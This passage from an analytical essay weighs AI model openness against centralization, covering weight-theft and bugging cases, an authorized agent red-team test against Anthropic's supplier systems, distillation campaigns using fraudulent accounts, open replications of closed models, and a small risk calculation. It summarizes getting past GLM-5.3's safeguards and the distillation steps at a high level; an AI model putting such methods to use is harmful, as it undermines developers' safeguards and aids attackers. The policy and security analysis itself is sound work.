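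Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, and his trial starts on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors respond that the investigation isn't over. In November, a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026).

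The other October case was a test by the security startup Cathedral, which announced on 26 October that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral says it was working within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for security flaws. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems, but said they never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

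Anthropic also says that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software directly, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*. By that account, the 12 hours cover only the successful part of the work. Cathedral sells AI security tools and had a reason to make the result sound dramatic, while Anthropic had a reason to play it down. If Anthropic is right, its core systems were harder to enter than its suppliers' software. But salary records and staff messages could still help a spy choose which employees to approach.

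### How distillation works

Distillation doesn't require a break-in. The copier (whose model is the *student*) only needs to be able to ask the stronger model (the *teacher*) a great many questions:

1. The copier collects prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the teacher. If the teacher's developer has banned it, it may use false accounts or resellers.
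3. It saves the answers, along with any visible reasoning, and discards the bad ones.
4. It trains the student on what remains, adjusting the weights so that the teacher's answers become more probable.
5. It tests the student and collects more prompts where the student is still weak.

Developers routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. They can see the probability the larger model gave to every possible next word. Someone who buys access usually sees only the words it produced, and so gets less training information from each answer.

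### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like those of ordinary busy customers.

By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, more than nine times the February total, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI likewise accused Moonshot at the end of the month.

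The US government supported the companies. On 8 September, the security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory alleges that the firms had extracted billions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It describes distillation as the core of the firms' development strategy.

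China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. A spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation and that the US government was trying to suppress competition (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation is a common technique, as Anthropic also says, but that does not answer the complaint about false accounts. The accusers have commercial and political interests, and outsiders cannot check the companies' logs.

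### How much ability distillation transfers

U.S. agencies say distillation makes AI development significantly faster and cheaper. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

The amount of text copied from a model is a poor guide to its effect, because a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large one. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens copied from American models would have been less than a thousandth of the total. DeepSeek showed how much a small amount can do in January 2025, when it distilled its own R1 model into a much smaller one using about 800,000 examples. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead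 trained the same small model by trial and error, it scored 47%.

Other evidence suggests that copying works less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well.

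The two results are compatible. Distillation seems to work well for a skill that the examples cover thoroughly, if the student model already has most of the necessary knowledge, but it is a poor way to teach broad knowledge. DeepSeek also had unrestricted access to R1's reasoning, which an outsider copying a closed model may lack.

Someone copying a closed model to get help with biological weapons would need many of its answers on that subject, and the developer's filters should block most of them. Hacking skills are harder to protect this way because they depend heavily on general programming skill, which developers sell to everyone. Anthropic says a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the copier publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can use the copied skills without monitoring by the original developer.

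### How well developers protect their weights

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report from 2024. It defines five security levels (SL) by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
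| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers, in a standard operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

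There is little public evidence about how secure the companies are, and some of it is already old. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced stronger protections, intended to stop criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That target is close to SL3. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by a group of forecasters, made an informed guess that a leading developer would be at about SL2 late that year. Neither source suggests that a developer could keep out a determined superpower. In November 2026, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) was still urging Washington to treat the companies' security as a national security responsibility.

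One of Anthropic's protections limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, which helps explain why weights may be harder to steal than documents. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and a thief can send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm. Stealing the weights would take 23 days, compared with minutes at most for Ding's 2,000 pages.

RAND's scale rates how well a company protects its model weights, so the incidents of 2026 are a poor measure of a company's rating. A developer could protect its weights to SL3 while a contractor or a personnel system remained easy to breach.

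### Whether concentration attracts more attacks

In most of the known cases, the person responsible already had some legitimate access or got in through a supplier. A merged project would also have employees and suppliers, so better defences against outside hackers would not be enough to secure it. But the public record may overstate the insiders' share, because companies and prosecutors can describe only the thefts they detect, and a skilled foreign intelligence service is harder to catch than a careless employee.

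None of the cases shows that centralization itself increased the number of attacks, because they all happened while several companies were competing. The 2026 cases are weak evidence that leaders attract more thieves. Anthropic appears in them most often, and it had an exceptionally capable model in April, but it published its source code by mistake, and Cathedral says it was testing under Anthropic's programme. Ding stole from Google before the current race had fully begun.

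Better evidence would come from counting serious theft attempts, including failed ones, against each developer over time. The lead in AI changes hands fairly often, so if the attempts followed it from one company to the next, exclusivity would probably be attracting them. A company a year ahead should also face more attempts than one a month ahead. An intelligence service's instructions to its agents would be more direct evidence, if they ever became public.

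A rise in attacks on the leading company would be weak evidence that its lead attracted them, because AI has made hacking easier for everyone and companies have become better at detecting it. If recorded attempts against the leader rose from 50 to 100 in a year while those against its competitors rose from 50 to 95, almost all of the leader's increase would have some other cause. Researchers studying mergers would also need to compare merged companies with similar unmerged ones, adjusting for their numbers of employees and suppliers.

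Developers may already have some of the data for such a test in their records of distillation attempts. The agencies say Chinese firms copied from at least four American developers at once and looked for the best abilities of each. A firm that can copy from several good models can switch to another when one developer blocks it. If the American companies merged, all of that copying effort would be directed at a single project, even if the total effort did not grow.

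## Open copies made in response to closed models

A closed developer can lose its exclusive hold on a capability even if nobody steals or distils its model. Once it announces the model, others know that such a model can be built, and those with enough computing power can try to build their own. Since 2019, several groups have built such models and published the weights, often saying they did so because the original was closed.

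### The copies of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

In August, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models before became the first to release a copy of the full-sized GPT-2, which they called OpenGPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they rebuilt something similar from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They wanted other people to build on the model and use it to detect machine-written text. They also argued that because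 GPT-2 was not hard to replicate, OpenAI's delay in releasing it did not make sense.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained his own copy two months earlier and planned to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI, because he thought undermining a developer's attempt at caution would set a bad precedent. His copy may not have been very good. In *Addendum* he admitted that he had lacked some details of OpenAI's method and had let test material get into his training data.

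A year later Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who set out to release an open copy of GPT-3, something he had declined to do with GPT-2. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept the weights private. EleutherAI first assembled the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text, and then trained three models of increasing size, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The largest had 20 billion weights, or *parameters*, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-NeoX's builders said that researchers, particularly in AI safety, needed large models whose inner workings they could study.

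Copies as large as GPT-3 took about two years and needed richer backers. Meta trained OPT but gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. More than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, which they trained on a French public supercomputer. Anyone who accepted some restrictions on its use could download it. OpenAI had better models by the time these were released.

### ChatGPT, o1 and shorter delays

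After LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, people who wanted an open equivalent of ChatGPT could teach LLaMA to hold a conversation instead of training a model from scratch. Stanford researchers made Alpaca this way for less than $600, using answers from one of OpenAI's models. Vicuna followed within weeks, trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. The builders of both complained that academics could not properly study closed models. Both models were shallow copies. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation models generally pick up the original model's style but not its factual accuracy.

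In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, but hid both the reasoning and the training method. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, which had comparable scores, along with a paper explaining how to train such a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, so within days Hugging Face started a project, Open-R1, to reconstruct them.

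The delays below run from the closed model's announcement to the release of the copy's weights:

| Closed model | Open copy | Delay | Parameters in the copy | What the builders said they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | 1.5 billion | A base for others to build on; detection of machine-written text |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | GPT-Neo | 10 months | 2.7 billion | Open access for research, especially on safety |
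| GPT-3 | GPT-J | 12 months | 6 billion | As for GPT-Neo |
| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX | 20 months | 20 billion | As for GPT-Neo |
| GPT-3 | OPT | 23 months | 175 billion (on request) | Research that others could reproduce |
| GPT-3 | BLOOM | 25 months | 176 billion | An alternative to models held by a few rich organizations |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Vicuna | 4 months | 13 billion | Research that ChatGPT's secrecy prevented |
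| o1 (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 671 billion | Talent, reputation and an open research community |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 | Under 5 months | 753 billion | A challenge to Mythos's restricted access |

The table makes the copies look slightly better than they were, since most were weaker than the original. R1 did well on tests, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, however, can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay closed developers for.

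### The attempt to match Mythos

In June 2026 Z.ai's leadership was talking about reaching "Mythos-class" ability within six to nine months, according to LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model*. The company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that it presented the model as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. But Z.ai also imitated those restrictions by giving the model to selected partners first, promising to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, and holding back the weights while it strengthened the safeguards. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

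*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own description of the model, reports that the model found software flaws slightly better than the best closed models did but was much worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. Given six hours for each of 869 such tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 130 and the best closed model at 293. Its predecessor GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, had succeeded at 39. Z.ai says that the hacking ability developed faster than it expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically on such tasks, so the ability must have been largely intended.

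It is debatable whether this amounts to matching Mythos. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but the security company Irregular also found that the model could carry out complex attacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result so far for an open model, though still behind the leading models.

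Kimi K3, which came out a month before GLM-5.3, is a weaker example despite its 2.8 trillion parameters. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, report in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about half the time. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

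### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, and measures the lag in general ability as follows:

1. For each day, it takes the open model with the highest score so far.
2. It looks back for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better than that open model.
3. It counts the days between the two dates.
4. It averages the result over the whole period.

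From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months. This estimate depends heavily on Epoch's "not clearly better" criterion, which gives the open model the benefit of the doubt because scores are uncertain. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag rises to six months.

Open models lag further behind closed ones on tests whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers train harder towards the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 public and secret tests and finds that the lag is nearly twice as long on the secret ones. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is as good at hacking as closed models were six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that is early 2026, before Mythos.

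| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, secret tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, models up to June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
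| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The last two rows can't establish a trend, since AISI and Barry used different tests and different models. All of these figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just caught up with, not the time open developers will need to reach today's best. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 was already at 60. Closed developers also don't release everything they have, so the true gap may be larger.

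### Whether closure caused the copying

Keeping a model closed might lead people to build and publish one they would otherwise not have built. Even so, keeping the original model closed can't spread its abilities faster than publishing it would.

The early cases support this fairly well. EleutherAI probably would not have spent 20 months on a much smaller version of GPT-3 if OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights. When leading developers did release their models, others had less need to copy them. Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, so anyone who wanted BERT could download it. Facebook researchers still replicated it, but they did so to improve the training method.

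Biology offers a closer comparison, because the same developer tried both policies. In 2021 Google DeepMind published the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In May 2024 it announced AlphaFold 3 but offered only limited use through a website. By November two other groups had published the weights of similar models, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, and DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's weights to academics. A team had also rebuilt the open AlphaFold 2 to get training code that DeepMind had withheld, but the need for that copy was much less urgent.

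The Chinese cases are weaker evidence that closed models prompt open copies, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai would almost certainly have released strong open models in 2025 and 2026 whatever OpenAI and Anthropic did. All three were publishing weights before o1 or Mythos existed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives a developer only a temporary advantage and that publishing attracts talented staff. Open release also gives a country influence. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts the Chinese share of model downloads on Hugging Face over the past year at 41%.

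The closed models probably influenced what the Chinese developers aimed for. OpenAI's o1 showed that training models to reason at length was worthwhile, but it would have shown this just as well if OpenAI had published it. R1 is therefore better evidence that demonstrating a capability prompts copying than that secrecy does. The evidence from GLM-5.3 is more mixed, because Z.ai named Mythos as its target and complained about the restrictions, but it also had customers to win.

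So on path two, a merged project could lead others to replicate its work just by announcing what it had achieved, even if nobody resented it. But it might face fewer capable imitators than OpenAI does now, because it would employ many of the people who know how to build such models.

### Whether the June order won customers for open models

When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it gave open developers a good sales argument. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026), Z.ai began promoting GLM-5.2 on "supply certainty", meaning that no company or government could switch off a copy on the customer's own machines. The order did not influence the model itself, which came out one day later, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes.

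There is little evidence so far that the order changed foreign governments' plans. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* analyses the best baseline, an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of 50 language-model projects, 23 were built at least partly on an existing open model, most often Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen gained about one new project a quarter in 2025, including projects in Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. But the count stops in January 2026, five months before the order. If the order had an effect, later editions should show Chinese or home-grown models gaining faster than they did in 2025. A government afraid of being cut off could also choose an American open model such as Google's Gemma, which the order did not touch.

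Govrin reports in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* that 21 Asia-Pacific economies endorsed open-source AI in the Chengdu Statement on 24 July. The United States was one of them, so the statement is very unlikely to have been a protest against American controls.

### What slows a copy down

Computing power is the most obvious obstacle, but a follower seems to need much less of it than the leader did. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, the open model Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of the computation that went into GPT-5 and scored almost as well less than six months later. The cost of matching an old model also keeps falling. In May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy showed how to train the smallest GPT-2 for $20 (Willison 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Two months later he trained the full-sized GPT-2 for $672. OpenGPT-2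 had cost about 74 times as much.

American chip controls make computing power scarcer in China. Pukar Hamal, who runs the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that Chinese developers lack both the best chips and enough data to compete at the frontier. Just Security accepts that export controls cause delays but doubts that they can decide who leads. The lag of four to seven months fits both views, because nobody knows how long it would be without the controls.

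Keeping methods unpublished also delays followers somewhat. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to get details of GPT-2 from OpenAI and failed, but their copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the texts they tested. The secrecy about o1 lasted four months, until DeepSeek published a paper on the method and others no longer had to work it out themselves.

Open developers could slow copying more than any of this by publishing less. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its extra hacking ability came from the later, usually cheaper stages of training. Anyone with enough skill and computing power could try something similar on a strong base model that is already public. If developers stopped publishing strong base models, imitators would have to pay for all of the training themselves. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, and Meta's AI chief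 said the current version was not suitable for open release. Before Meta added safeguards, the model had crossed the company's threshold for high biological and chemical risk. Alibaba has also signalled that it will publish less, according to Consensus Drift.

A published model may still be hard to run. Cornelißen points out that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary home computer has. A criminal group could rent suitable machines, but a curious teenager might have to wait for a comparable model that runs on a home computer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within about a year.

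### What defenders did with the time

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and someone else published a copy six months after the staged release began. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by the time it released the full model, so the delay probably prevented little harm.

The delay after Mythos mattered much more. In June, Andrew Strait of AISI estimated that open models were five to seven months behind the leading systems (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The weights of GLM-5.3, a less capable model than Mythos, came out less than five months after the Mythos announcement. In the meantime, Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, Fasano and colleagues report. This is the best evidence that keeping a model closed can give defenders useful time.

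Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until the developer has fixed it and users have installed the fix. With open-source software such as the Firefox browser, the corrected code is often public before the update reaches users, and an attacker can compare it with the old code to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. So a defender who uses the head start to repair software also has to deliver the repair faster than before.

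The head start also went to relatively few defenders. Anthropic had given about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, and everyone else had to rely on those organizations' work or use weaker tools. For some, an open model was the first good model they could use freely. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such defences could stop millions of other attacks. A critic quoted in the same article replies that hospitals cannot change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

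The hospital's problem is worse if it starts preparing only when the open model comes out. Britain's NCSC dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, within weeks of GLM-5.3's release. The agency did not name the open models that attackers were using, so GLM-5.3 may not have contributed to the rise.

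## A calculation that joins the two paths

Martin and Pindyck (2015) found in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes can choose policies far from the best if it considers each in isolation. A small model shows how this applies to openness and centralization. Its numbers are all invented, so they illustrate how the links between the two interact but do not estimate any real risk.

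### Two policies and five probabilities

Under openness, developers publish the weights of the most capable models. Under centralization, a single project builds those models and keeps them closed. The model needs five probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that openness leads to a misuse disaster.
- *r* is the chance that a misuse disaster leads to lasting control.
- *e* is the chance that centralization leads directly to lasting control, without a disaster.
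- *t* is the chance that the capability escapes from the central project, whether by theft, leak, distillation or replication.
- *d* is the chance that an escape ends in a misuse disaster.

A misuse disaster and lasting control each count as a loss of 1, so a policy's expected loss is the chance of a disaster plus the chance of lasting control.

Under openness, the chance of a disaster is *m*, and the chance that a disaster happens and then leads to lasting control is *m* times *r*. The expected loss is:

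*m* + *mr* = *m*(1 + *r*)

Under centralization, a disaster requires an escape followed by misuse, which has a chance of *td*. Lasting control can come about directly, with chance *e*, or through an escape, a disaster and the government's response, with chance *tdr*. Simply adding *e* and *tdr* would count lasting control twice whenever both happened. If the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is (1 − *e*)(1 − *tdr*), and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of lasting control. The expected loss is:

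*td* + 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *tdr*)

The usual view of the debate leaves out the links, so it sets *r* and *t* to zero. If *m* and *e* are both 0.2, each policy then has an expected loss of 0.2, and the choice depends only on which danger someone fears more. The other rows of the table add the links, keeping *m*, *e* and *d* at 0.2. In each sum, the first term is the chance of a disaster and the second is the chance of lasting control.

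| Case | *r* | *t* | Loss under openness | Loss under centralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 0 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Leaky project | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 | 0.1 + 0.232 = 0.332 |
| Lasting crackdown | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 | 0.02 + 0.214 = 0.234 |
| Better-guarded project | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 | 0.05 + 0.216 = 0.266 |

The links make both policies look worse than before, but neither is better in every linked case. Openness is better if the project is leaky, and centralization is better in the other two. With *m*, *e* and *d* at 0.2, the policies tie when *t* equals *r*/(1 + 0.8*r*), and centralization is better when *t* is lower. The tie is at about 0.30 if *r* is 0.4, and about 0.52 if *r* is 0.9.

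Lowering *r* reduces the loss under both policies. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss under openness drops from 0.28 to 0.24, and the loss with a leaky project drops from 0.332 to 0.316. Openness gains more because it has more disasters for a government to react to. With the better-guarded project, centralization's loss falls only from 0.266 to 0.258, so openness now has the lower loss. Better security at the project lowers *t*, which helps only centralization.

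### When the trade-off disappears

In every row with links, openness still has the higher chance of disaster and centralization the higher chance of lasting control. The links change how much of one risk is traded for the other, but they don't remove the trade-off. With some other numbers, though, one policy is worse on both counts.

If *e* is 0.1 instead of 0.2 in the lasting-crackdown case, openness has an 18% chance of ending in lasting control, compared with about 12% for centralization. Its chance of disaster is also ten times that of centralization. Someone who cared only about lasting control would still choose centralization.

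Centralization is worse on both counts whenever *td* is greater than *m*. This could happen if a merged project got far ahead and lost something much more dangerous than anything developers would have published. For example, if *m* is 0.1, *t* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 20% under centralization and 10% under openness, so someone who cared only about misuse should prefer openness.

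Otherwise, the ranking can depend on how bad each outcome is. Lasting control might deserve more weight than a disaster because it could continue for generations. If it counts as twice as bad in the case of the better-guarded project, openness has an expected loss of 0.36 and centralization 0.482, so openness becomes the better policy. A weight of just over 1.1 is enough for this. In the lasting-crackdown case, openness is better only if lasting control is more than five times as bad as a disaster.

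The same adjustment can work the other way. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, which is also irreversible. If a disaster counts double and lasting control counts once, even the leaky project does better than openness, with a weighted total of 0.432 against 0.48.

### What one round leaves out

Developers release new models every few months, so the risks recur. Over five generations of models, the numbers for the better-guarded project give an average of one disaster under openness and 0.25 under centralization. The chance that lasting control has begun by the end is 34% under openness and 70% under centralization. If each disaster counts as 1 unit of harm and lasting control adds 1 only when it begins, the expected total is 1.34 under openness and 0.95 under centralization, so centralization is better. If lasting control instead adds 1 in every generation that it lasts,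 the totals are 2.08 and 2.70, and openness is better. Over a single generation, the two ways of counting give the same totals.

The probabilities may also depend on one another. A project could reduce leaks by monitoring its staff, their contacts and anyone with enough chips to copy its work, but the same monitoring would make lasting control easier. Suppose this cuts *t* from 0.5 to 0.25 but raises *e* from 0.2 to 0.3. The expected loss then rises from 0.332 to 0.364. The value of *r* may differ between the two policies, because a government has fewer mild responses to a disaster caused by an open-weight model than to one caused by a model it can switch off.

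Both *t* and *d* combine very different ways the weights could escape. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a foreign state steals the weights and a 10% chance that an insider posts them online instead. If theft by a state leads to disaster 5% of the time and a leak by an insider does so 40% of the time, the leak accounts for two thirds of the total chance of disaster, even though the theft is four times as likely.

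A disaster could also weaken a government, since voters might blame the central project for losing its model and demand that it be broken up. If a disaster had a 50% chance of ending lasting control that had already begun directly, the leaky project's expected loss would fall only slightly, from 0.332 to 0.322, because disasters and such control rarely occur in the same round. The effect would be larger if governments with lasting control were especially prone to disasters.

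Delay enters the formula through *d*, which defenders can lower if they have more time. The result depends only on the product of *t* and *d*. A project that is certain to lose its capability, but gives defenders enough time to halve *d* to 0.1, therefore does exactly as well as the leaky project, which has an even chance of keeping its capability.

### Published models of the choice

None of the published models described here includes both a disaster that leads to lasting control and a central project that leaks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest. It compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. In its model, sophisticated attackers can steal, distil or buy a substitute for a closed AI model, while opportunistic attackers mostly have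 to wait for a public release, as do many defenders. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, keeping an AI model closed gives those attackers an advantage.

That does not settle which policy is best, because a release also arms the opportunists. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy came out best in some of them:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
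|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 44% |
| Early access for defenders, then publication | 31% |
| Controlled access | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 7% |

These shares are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges of the assumptions, and in 32% when the ranges were wider. The model includes the danger that someone captures a controlled system politically, which is part of *e*, only as one component of a lump-sum cost that is zero in the main example. Raising that cost across its range cut the share of combinations in which controlled access was best from 26% to 13%. The model has no equivalent of *r*.

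Early access for defenders does even better in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), which models a developer deciding when to give defenders and attackers a new AI model. Because a flaw takes longer to repair than to exploit, releasing the AI model to both sides at once helps defenders little, and withholding it from both gives defenders no lead. In the paper's calculation for Mythos Preview, the best policy was to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access, which reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27.

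That figure is less precise than it looks. Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of what each model could do from a panel of five security experts simulated by GPT-5.1. They also assume that attackers cannot get the new model during the exclusive period, which amounts to setting *t* to zero for that period. However, outsiders were using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker searching the same software for flaws. In this model, withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be the best policy, depending partly on how much is lost by delaying wider access. The length of the defenders' head start also affects how much of the damage the bank should have to pay for. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness as a spectrum,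 with developers adjusting how open their releases are in response to competition and regulation.

Other economists study a danger that the five probabilities omit, a catastrophe caused by racing to build advanced AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, so consolidation can help in some circumstances. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, agrees that more competitors increase the danger but finds that complete openness could also remove that increase. If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Gan's main example, that pace cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 4%. Real releases are late and incomplete,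 as Gan points out, so they would achieve less.

The probabilities in the small model are also fixed, whereas real developers react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time and that share the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, self-interest can lead them to hold back without government intervention. Restraint is harder to sustain the longer each firm can hide its progress, which is a reason to worry about secret projects even when nobody is trying to steal from them.

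Developers also decide for themselves whether to publish. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, find that developers far behind in the race have the strongest incentive to publish, because they gain help and reputation while giving the leaders little. The developers in their model care only about their position in the race, so harm from misuse does not affect their decision. A policy of openness or centralization would have to change or override those incentives.

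### Which of the numbers history can inform

History offers the most evidence about *r*, which is the chance that a government takes sweeping powers after a disaster multiplied by the chance that those powers then last without effective checks. If the first is 80% and the second is 50%, *r* is 0.4. The responses to 9/11 and COVID-19 suggest that the first can be high and that the second varies widely between countries such as the United States and Hungary. A value of 0.9 is therefore hard to defend for a country with independent courts and a strong legislature, though no past emergency involved a weapon that anyone could copy.

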